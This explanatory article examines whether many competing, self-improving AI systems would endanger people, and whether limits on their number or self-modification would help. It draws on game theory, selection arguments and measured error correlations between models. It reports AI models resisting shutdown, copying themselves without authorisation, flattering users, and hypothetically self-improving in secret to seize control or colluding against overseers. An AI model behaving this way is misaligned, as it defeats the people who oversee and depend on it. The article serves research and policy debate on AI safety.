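# Would many competing, self-improving AI systems be safe, and would limiting their number or their self-modification help?

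## What "many AI systems" and "self-modification" mean

Whether people could live safely among many AI systems that compete and improve themselves is an open question in AI safety and AI governance. For example, ten developers (companies, states or other groups that build AI) might each run an AI system that helps to build its own successor, with each successor doing a larger share of the work on the next. If one developer stopped, the other nine would go on, and the one that stopped would fall behind without making the world much safer. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay that the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a pause by one laboratory alone would change who leads but accomplish much less than a pause that several laboratories could verify.

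Governments might ease the race by allowing only a few AI systems or by stopping AI systems from changing themselves. The effect of either limit would depend on what counts as a system and what counts as a change.

### Developers, models and copies

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, tools and memory it runs with. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A developer can train many models and run many copies of each at once, with each copy working on its own task. A limit on "the number of AI systems" could therefore apply to developers, distinct models or running copies.

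These populations differ in size by many orders of magnitude. The research group Epoch AI counts publicly announced models by the computation used to train them. Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, was the first in its dataset to exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the trend holds, about 30 models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

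One model can run as millions of copies, so a single developer could field a workforce larger than any employer's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a rough calculation from late 2025, starts from an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person does on the same job. It used between 100,000 and a million on software tasks that take a human an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The unit is a person's daily output on tasks that the model can do at all, so it is only a loose guide to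 how many copies run at any moment.

A cap on one of these quantities does not limit the others. If a treaty allowed only two developers, each could still train a dozen models for different purposes and run millions of copies of each. If it allowed only two models, ten companies could license them and give their copies rival instructions, so copies with identical weights would compete on behalf of different owners. If it allowed only a million copies, all ten developers could still compete with a hundred thousand each, and the cap would push them towards larger and faster models.

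Copies are also hard to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists some of the reasons: operators can clone a system, fork it into diverging versions or move it between machines, and one machine may run several models. It therefore also considers measuring the computation performed, which avoids having to decide what counts as one individual. This approach has obvious appeal for regulators because chips are physical objects, but total computation does not show how many independent actors it supports.

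Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, address that problem for the law. In their opening example, a household AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult another company's model, a cluster of cheap open-source agents and the home's voice assistant, and the household ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. This could count as one actor, eighteen, or one for each brand of model. Arbel and colleagues argue that the useful way to count is by goals. Their illustration is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. If each cares only about her own fate, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. But if both are content as long as either succeeds, a court has to treat them as a single agent.

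The same reasoning applies to competition among AI systems. A million copies of a model may act as one party if they share a goal, while two copies may act as separate parties if their instructions conflict. Ten companies' products could amount to fewer than ten independent actors if their goals converge. A little evidence suggests that the distinction already affects how models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when a sentence in the prompt described them as the only copy. This is suggestive at best, because that sentence also made the shutdown sound more serious.

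### Where a system can change

Self-modification means any lasting change that a system makes to its own weights, code, memory or goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and orders the methods used during deployment by how long their effects last. When a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, the improvement ends with the task, so it does not count as self-modification. Weight updates that a system makes while in use may last for a session. Changes to the software around the model accumulate indefinitely.

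*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing self-improving systems by the layer they change: the prompt, the memory and stored skills, the weights, or the surrounding code. When judging a restriction on self-modification, it helps to count the prompt as part of the other layers and to add two more, the system's goals and the design of its successor.

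Notes and memory are the easiest layer to change. An agent that has solved a problem can save the procedure, often with working code attached, and load it the next time. So far the gains are modest. On one benchmark that Chen and colleagues report, procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, but those written by language models brought no measurable gain. The risk is that a corrupted procedure in a shared library can spread to every agent that uses the library.

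The software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, includes its standing instructions, its tools, the code that divides up its work and the rules for when to stop. Some research systems rewrite this software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of altered versions of its own code and tests each one on programming problems. People can read and undo such changes, but a model's weights are far harder to interpret. Systems help change their weights by generating their own training data or by grading the answers they then train on.

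Arbel and colleagues point out that a system's goals depend on its pretraining and later training, the developer's instructions, the user's requests and the memories the system has gathered. A change to memory can therefore change a system's goals without changing its weights. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguishes several ways goals can shift. A system may adopt new subgoals, reinterpret the words of its final goal, or tamper with its reward signal. Its final goal may also drift by accident when the system has to transfer it to a new architecture. Such accidental drift would be hard to reverse, because a system that judges by its new goal has no reason to restore the old one.

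Designing a successor differs from self-modification because the improvement appears in another model, and the system doing the designing need not change.

| Layer | Example | Can it change while the weights stay frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | An agent saves a procedure and reuses it | Yes |
| Surrounding software | An agent rewrites its own tools or instructions | Yes |
| Weights | A model trains on answers it has graded itself | No |
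| Goals | New instructions or memories redirect the system | In part; what training instilled remains |
| Successor | A system designs and trains another model | Yes |

Freezing the weights therefore fully prevents changes to only one layer. A broader freeze, under which a system may not change itself in any way without human approval, would cover memory and software too. But an agent that cannot keep notes is of little use on a project that lasts for weeks. The rule would still need to cover building other systems, or the system could create a successor. Turchin also describes ways a system could become more capable without changing its own design, such as obtaining more hardware or making copies of itself. A limit on self-modification alone would not prevent copying.

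### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI designing better AI, which designs better AI in turn, with little or no human work in between. A program can modify itself without RSI. Zhang and colleagues use a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that begins with programs, such as computer viruses, that rewrite their own code without getting better at anything. The next level covers programs that improve their performance by a fixed method and meet diminishing returns. Only programs at the top level get better at improving themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system that had convincingly reached that level by July 2026.

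RSI can also happen without self-modification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that agents, people, automated tests and computers may together form a research process that makes each generation of AI better at producing the next, even though no program edits itself. Drexler (2019) based his account of AI's future in *Reframing Superintelligence* on this possibility. He expected automated research spread across many specialised systems to drive progress, and contrasted this with the older picture of a single opaque agent improving itself. If he is right, a ban on self-modification would restrain such an agent but would not stop the automated research.

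RSI differs from people using AI to do AI research in how much the people still do. Chen and colleagues distinguish arrangements in which a person reviews each change, those in which an automatic test selects the changes and people audit the results, and closed loops with no human review. In nearly all the work they surveyed, people audit an automatic process. Weaker loops predate the current excitement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts automated searches for better network designs and AI-assisted chip design among them. At Anthropic, AI writes most of the code, but people still choose most of the problems, and Anthropic does not call this full RSI.

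Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) vary. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies the term to any process in which a system helps to modify itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version for further work and improvement. An agent that keeps refining its own notes could qualify. Statements that RSI has begun and that it is years away can therefore both be correct, depending on the definition. Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that he was in a working group in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI and soon found that it had to define the term more clearly. He doubts that human approval would mean much if AI did everything except approve its own steps and the approvers could no longer follow the work.

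The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of a "seed AI" that would improve its own capacity to improve, and Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will help. RSI was theory for most of this time, but by 2026 it had become a business plan. Recursive Superintelligence, a four-month-old company with fewer than 30 employees and no product, raised $650 million,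 according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). In July it agreed to buy $410 million of computing from Amazon. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Who holds power

The number of AI systems can differ from the number of parties that hold power. In a multipolar world, several AI systems or their owners hold power, and none controls the rest. According to a wiki entry on the EA Forum (2021), the term "multipolar" comes from international relations, where scholars speak of one, two or more centres of power.

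The contrasting case is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It may contain great variety, as a liberal state contains citizens who want different things.

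A million copies of one model would be many systems within a singleton if they all served a single world government, but they would belong to a multipolar world if they served ten rival governments. Some proposals call for a small fixed set of named AI systems that do not compete and that prevent the creation of any others. If such a set could really prevent all others and settle major questions jointly, it would have the powers that Bostrom lists in his definition of a singleton. It looks more like a singleton with several members than a reduced form of competition.

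A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment and rivalry are separate sources of danger, because perfectly obedient systems could serve owners at war with one another, and a system with no rivals could still be misaligned. RSI might make misalignment worse. Favaro and Clark worry that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

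### The evidence

Nobody can try out the ten-developer world in advance, so the evidence is indirect. Philosophers and safety researchers reason from the incentives of competing agents; some conclude that rivalry would end in disaster, others that rivals would hold one another in check. They can identify a mechanism this way, but they can't establish how often it would operate. Game theorists work out what developers would do under stated payoffs, and their answers change with those payoffs. Proofs about self-modifying programs are exact, but the programs are idealised. Researchers have also had real AI agents compete or modify themselves, but in small settings and with weaker models than the ones people fear. There is also a record of competition for real money among AI companies and in automated markets, but people could still switch those systems off.

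Written designs, draft treaties and laws show what a limit would have to specify, while studies of enforcement examine whether anyone could make developers comply. A limit can fail because it covers too little or because developers break it. For example, ten developers might all obey a ban on changing weights but keep racing by designing successor systems. If they signed a ban that also covered successors, one of them might break it in secret.

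## Arguments that competing, self-improving systems would be unstable

There are five arguments that a world of many competing, self-improving AI systems would go badly for people. They rest on different premises, so a limit that removes one danger may leave another in place.

### Racing to self-improve

The argument most relevant to self-modification is Caspar Oesterheld's in *Self-improvement races*, a post on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing suffering. He compares a system that modifies itself to a charity that hires a successful new director. The charity may grow, but it may also become something its founders would not have approved of.

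His first premise is that systems that improve themselves faster gain an advantage in a conflict. His second is that changes that probably work are easier to find than changes proved to work, because the proven changes are a subset of the probable ones. Results in mathematical logic further limit what such proofs can cover. A system that adopts any change that passes a test will therefore improve faster than one that waits for a proof, but a change that passes a test may still alter the system's goals. When several systems compete head to head, each has a reason to take that risk, and the likely winner is a system with goals that none of the competitors started with.

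Human groups racing to build AI face a similar temptation, but Oesterheld thinks AI systems might have less reason to resist it. Two rival governments share most of their values, compared with an AI whose goals are arbitrary, so each may prefer the other's victory to a takeover by uncontrolled AI. That gives both a reason to be careful. An AI system with human values has less reason to be careful when its rival has alien ones, because the rival's victory may be as bad for it as a drift in its own goals.

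Whether caution is a system's better strategy can depend on how much it values a rival's victory. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful system has a 30% chance of winning with its goals intact. A reckless one has an 80% chance of winning, but in half of those cases its goals drift into something worthless by its original standards. An intact victory scores 100 and a drifted one 0. If the rival's victory scores 60, because the two systems share most of their values, caution has an expected score of 72 and recklessness 52. If the rival's victory scores 0, the expected scores are 30 for caution and 40 for recklessness.

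Oesterheld himself gives the best reply, that AI systems may be better than people at communicating and negotiating compromises. Two systems that could reach a binding deal would not need to risk altering their own goals to compete. Adding hardware or making copies of itself would be a safer way for a system to get ahead, but in a close race it would probably make the risky changes as well. How unstable the competition would be depends largely on how often ordinary capability improvements alter a system's goals. Oesterheld gives reasons to expect some risk but does not estimate its size.

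### Selection for systems that spread

Dangerous systems could also come to dominate without any of them deciding to take risks. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that together produce natural selection in any population: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old designs and data, and copy the successful ones.

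Hendrycks adds the premise that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a company is more likely to keep a system that is built into its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes make more money. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers will sell systems that outcompete its own.

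Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that make animals cooperate would protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity would last only while people had something to offer. AI systems that favoured their relatives would favour one another. Since a generation of AI could take minutes, selection might change the population before anyone noticed.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets the three conditions, but it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. So far, people decide which AI systems to train, release and discard, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. They add that a system that deliberately redesigned itself would choose its changes with foresight, so even RSI need not be blind selection.

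Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army can select for lethal systems just as some breeders selected for fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. They set aside a separate argument, instrumental convergence, which holds that a system would seek power and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

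The disagreement is then about how firmly people control the breeding. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. When Boudry objected that ecosystem scenarios were still a long way off, they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves without authorisation.

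Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that people bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. He also denies that a language model deceives anyone for its own benefit, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This second point seems too strong. A model that flatters its users may keep more of them, and its developer may then train the next model in the same way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry but describes AI as selected to be sycophantic. Hendrycks lists sycophancy among the traits that spread because they make a system look useful. Sycophancy is very different from a drive to dominate, but it suggests that people select for traits they notice, which are not always the traits they want.

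The two sides favor similar limits on AI copying. According to a release from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state can do better by attacking a rival that is about to become much stronger. This is true when no higher authority can hold the rival to its promises and the state would lose more by waiting than by fighting, even if both sides would prefer a lasting settlement.

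In Fearon's model, state A's chance of winning a war rises from p₁ in the present period to p₂ in the next and stays there. State B values each period at δ times the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1, and a war would cost it C. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up rather than fight. B therefore gains by attacking at once, even if A offers it everything for the present period, whenever

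δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

For example, let the discount factor δ be 0.9, and let A's chance of winning a war rise from 50% now to 80% next period. Suppose that holding everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, and so 10 if held forever, and that a war reduces each side's payoff by 1. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything, so it can expect 4 (half of 10, minus 1). If it waits, A will be able to claim 90% from the next period on, and B can expect at most 1.9. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war. But B attacks because A cannot commit to keeping the split once it is stronger.

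In this model, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to attack. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions, so better information would not prevent the war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to states racing towards superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of an attack before one state gets there. RSI could make the rise from p₁ to p₂ unusually large and fast. The parties could also be AI systems, if each expected the other to improve and neither could make a credible promise.

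Fearon himself has since argued that AI gives nuclear-armed states little reason to strike first. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about the race to build AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people (AGI). North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To attack such a state safely, even a rival with AGI would have to destroy every weapon in a single operation it could never rehearse, or build a perfect defence. The weaker state could hide its weapons, choose its moves at random or smuggle bombs into the rival's cities. In the 1995 model, p₂ would therefore not rise very far where a state's survival is at stake.

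This reply is strong, but it covers only states whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could prompt leaders to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. He also notes that attacks much smaller than an invasion, such as sabotage, hacking and assassination, can stay hidden, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

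In his earlier paper, Fearon suggests that a rising state may have an incentive to transfer some of the sources of its power to its rival, so that the balance never shifts far enough to justify a war. By analogy, a leading AI developer might share its models or computing capacity with a rival. This could reassure the rival, but it would also increase the number of parties with powerful AI.

### Handing over decisions

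People could lose control even if there were no attack and every system did what its owner asked. Hendrycks describes how this might begin. A company gives an AI system detailed instructions for its advertising. After a year without serious mistakes, the managers simply ask for a new campaign based on past successes. The company drops its checks because they never find anything and seem like a waste of money. Later it gives its systems bank accounts, authority over other systems and the power to hire and fire.

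Each of these steps may make sense to the owner who takes it, and an owner who refuses will lose business to those who accept. The speed of AI systems adds to the pressure. Hendrycks supposes that an AI system might think a million times faster than a person, so a manager's one-second pause would last about eleven days for the system. Competing owners would therefore keep handing over decisions to AI systems until people had little influence left.

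Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 and applied it to whole economies, cultures and states. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation, and they would have less reason to serve people if AI could replace both. AI systems might also design new systems and decide for themselves which others to trust. The result could resemble an ecosystem, with many specialised systems and no centre that anyone could switch off. Inspecting each system separately might then miss the danger, which would lie in how the systems interact.

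But competition does not always reduce safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators require it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. If customers, courts and regulators punished companies for giving up oversight of their AI, competition would favour the companies that kept it.

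Fearon's 2025 chapter suggests another limit on how quickly AI systems could take over decisions from people. An AI system may design a brilliant weapon, but people must still build the factories and settle thousands of details, often with conflicting aims. Some questions, such as how to share health care fairly, have no answer that a faster system could calculate. People would therefore stay involved in many decisions for longer than the difference in thinking speed implies.

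The airline example works better for accidents than for a slow loss of human influence. Everyone can see a plane crash, and a court can decide who should pay for it. A company that hands its strategy to an AI system may never cause such an accident, and its customers may like the lower prices. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, because it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works.

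### One bad actor

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, assumes that developers will learn to build AI that reliably follows orders. He expects progress to be slow enough that no group can safely stop the others from catching up, so systems capable of recursive self-improvement will spread to more and more owners. Sooner or later, he argues, an owner will tell a system to hide, improve itself in secret and take over, and the system, because it follows orders, will try. If the first to attack usually wins, the outcome is disaster.

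Herd thinks the worst owner is also the most likely to act first, because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction, while someone with selfish plans may not. Having mostly decent owners would therefore offer little protection.

The number of owners matters more for this argument than for the other four. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack. With nine owners, the number of states in the nuclear standoff that Herd uses for comparison, the chance of at least one attack is about 9% in the first year and 60% over ten years. With 200 owners, it is 87% in the first year. This fits Herd's view that people could survive with a handful of such systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely".

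One commenter on the post objected that if the first attacker can defeat everyone else and stay in power, the first responsible group to build such a system should be able to stop all the others. If that is too hard, it should be hard for a malicious owner too. Herd replies that an attack may be possible but very bloody, so responsible people put it off and ruthless ones do not. This explains why the two groups might behave differently, but it still assumes that attack has a large advantage over defence.

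Herd cites Eli Tyre's more exact version of that assumption, which requires that the weapons that decide the conflict favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that someone can develop them cheaply or in secret. Fearon gives some support to the second condition. He expects AGI's most worrying effect on national security to be that individuals and small groups gain access to biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. An attack with such weapons could kill a great many people without giving the attacker control of the world, so Fearon's prediction supports Herd's fear of disaster better than Herd's claim that the first attacker would win.

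### What the arguments depend on

| Argument | Does it need self-improvement? | Does it need competition? | Does the number matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement race | Yes | Yes | Two rivals are enough; more rivals with stranger goals make it worse |
| Selection | No, but it would speed selection up | Yes | It needs a varied population of systems |
| Preventive attack | No, but it could make power shift faster | Yes, between at least two parties | Two are enough |
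| Gradual loss of influence | No, but it widens the gap in speed | Yes, between owners | Two competing owners are enough |
| One bad actor | Herd assumes it | No; one willing attacker is enough | Yes, the risk grows with each new owner |

A complete freeze on self-modification and on AI-designed successors would end the self-improvement race if everyone obeyed it. It would also make a preventive attack less tempting, because power would shift more slowly. It would do less about selection or the handover of decisions to AI, since people would still choose, copy and rely on existing systems. Cutting the number of developers from ten to two would help most against the danger Herd describes, but the remaining two could still race, fear each other's growth and hand over decisions to keep up.

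Arguments like these can show that a danger follows from certain premises, and which premises to check, but not how likely the danger is. In a 1995 paper, for example, Fearon described two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. The logic is sound, but Fearon doubted that it had often caused wars by itself, and he found that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thought preventive motives were much more common, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Both arguments are valid, so historical evidence was needed to judge which had contributed to more wars.

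There is no such record for superintelligent AI, so the conclusions depend heavily on what powers a writer assumes it has. Herd's list of possible attacks runs from drone strikes to making the sun explode. Fearon compares this kind of reasoning to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players invent the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth building. Racing to get such AI first would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with that much power. The same worry applies to any plan to avoid the dangers of competition by leaving one or a few AI systems in control.

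## Arguments that many competing systems would protect people

If a single AI system controls everything and turns out to be misaligned, nobody else has the power to correct it. Among many systems of similar strength, a bad one would face rivals able to resist it, and people could learn from early failures before building later versions. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 post, argues that a single project could also fix one set of values for everyone, that ruthless people would compete to run it, and that rivals who expected it to take over might attack it first. The post concedes that many systems would bring their own dangers, including wide access to weapons and repeated takeover attempts.

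### Rivals that check one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin wants AI systems to police each other. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an essay for Wired, he argues that people will soon be too slow to follow what AI systems do, so only other AI systems will catch them cheating or lying. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) contrasts this with three pictures of AI that he thinks dominate the subject: a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere and a single all-powerful machine. He models his proposal on how societies already restrain powerful people, by letting rivals expose one another. In Reason (2024), he compares the AI systems to lawyers and suggests rewarding them with electricity or memory for pointing out each other's faults. Under his proposal, people would also refuse to do business with any AI system that could not show identification.

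Brin's scheme depends on a reliable way to tell copies of an AI system apart and keep track of them. A lawyer who cheats can lose a licence and a reputation, but an AI system that can drop its identity and carry on as a fresh copy has little to lose by cheating.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), argues that people would be safer with several AI systems than with one, whether or not the systems cared about them. Even a system that meant well might misread what people want and, for example, drug everyone to make them happy. If that system ruled alone, nothing could counteract the mistake, but several well-meaning systems could agree on rules in advance and punish any that took extreme measures. If no system cared about people, Wu still thinks extermination would be less likely with several, because one system might block another's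 attempt if it expected the other to gain more from it. If only some systems cared about people, people could side with the ones that supported them.

Wu's definition of competition, however, requires that no system can destroy or control another, which rules out a successful preventive attack, and most of what critics fear, by assumption. The protection is also weak if no system cares about people, because it lasts only while people's survival suits some rival system. Two systems that both wanted the land people live on would have no reason to block each other.

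### People as members of a coalition

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one superintelligent system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of such systems survives, about a tenth of them will almost certainly share human values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second scenario. The systems that shared human values would advocate for people. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions with systems that did not share their values, as small states do in international politics.

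Their main worry is a long war between AI systems, in which people could become civilian casualties. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single system might be safer. They also prefer many systems only if the friendly minority has real power. If none of the systems valued people, dividing the future among twenty of them would leave people no better off than giving it to one.

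Power might stay divided because weaker systems would combine against the strongest. A leader that could beat any one rival may still lose to several together, and rivals that see it pulling ahead have a reason to join forces, as European states often did against the strongest power among them. But the rivals need time to notice the threat and act, and the leader could improve itself too quickly for them to do so. Even if the balance held, the defences that stopped a misaligned system from taking over would also stop an aligned system from disabling the misaligned ones.

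Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simple model to ask when more than one system would survive. The first system prepares an attack. The second starts later, after a lag, and prepares a defence. The first system wins permanent control if

attack time < lag + defence time

For example, suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second system is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If it is 60 days behind, the attack comes a month before it starts on a defence. The time a system needs to become capable of attack or defence does not affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. The result depends on the gap between the systems, which tends to shrink as more developers compete.

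Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag will probably be longer than the attack time, and that a defence will probably take longer than an attack. Either would be enough to produce a single winner, so the outcome they favour seems hard to reach under their own model.

### Five systems instead of one

A small calculation shows what people would gain or lose by relying on several systems. Suppose that each system has a 70% chance of being aligned. One system alone is then safe 70% of the time. With five systems whose failures are independent, the chance that at least three are aligned is

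0.309 (exactly three) + 0.360 (exactly four) + 0.168 (all five) = 0.837

A majority of the five systems is aligned about 84% of the time, but all five are aligned only about 17% of the time. Five systems are safer than one if three good systems can contain two bad ones, but far more dangerous if a single bad system can do irreparable harm, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

Relying on a majority helps here only because each system is more likely than not to be aligned. With the 10% chance that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine, most of a group of five would be aligned less than 1% of the time, though at least one would be aligned 41% of the time. Their argument therefore works only if a minority of friendly systems is enough to protect people.

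The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently. If any flaw in one system is present in all five, perhaps because their developers used the same training method, then the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned. The chance of safety is then 70% however many systems there are.

### How often models fail together

Nobody has measured how often the goals of different AI systems go wrong together. The closest evidence comes from measurements of how often language models make the same mistakes on test questions.

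*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two collections of models. In the first, of 349 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% for random guessing. In the second, of 71 models, the figure was 60%, against 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that trend continues, the checks that better models provide on one another will be less independent.

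Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families as a panel of judges. Each model had to decide how one sentence related to another, for example whether it contradicted it, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean that they always failed together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

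independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is their average correlation. The nine models' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all the models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. That count is small, and any problem with a faulty answer key would inflate it. But Chen also proves that two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations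 and still differ in how often all their members fail together.

Buying the checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 models as they judged whether claims were true. The danger is that both accept the same false claim, so that neither raises an alarm. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at the rate

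p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

One set of tests read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the formula gives a 9.8% chance that both accept a given false claim when they share a family and 8.2% when they don't, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The measured rates were 9.8% and 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

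One way to model partial overlap is to assume a 39% chance that either all five systems fail or none do, and a 61% chance that their failures are independent. This gives the same correlation between pairs of systems that Kohli measured.

| What safety requires | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.39 | One shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned system | 99.8% | 88% | 70% |
| An aligned majority | 84% | 78% | 70% |
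| All five aligned | 17% | 38% | 70% |

Shared failures weaken the case for many systems if good systems can contain bad ones. But if one bad system is enough to cause a disaster, shared failures make having many systems less dangerous than independent failures would, because the failures tend to occur together.

The measurements cover wrong answers rather than wrong goals, and a trick question may fool two models whose goals have nothing in common, so the middle column is only an illustration. But the measurements bear directly on Brin's proposal, because a watchdog that makes the same mistake as the system it is watching will not report it. They also suggest that limiting the number of systems would weaken oversight less than it seems, since at Kohli's correlation ten models are worth 2.2 independent votes and two are worth 1.4.

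### Whether the systems would collude

Besides sharing mistakes, AI systems might deliberately cooperate against the people they are meant to serve. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 essay that reprints part of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that people can prevent such collusion by giving varied systems separate jobs. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to criticise them. People would choose a plan with advice from competing systems. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitored the work and reported to people.

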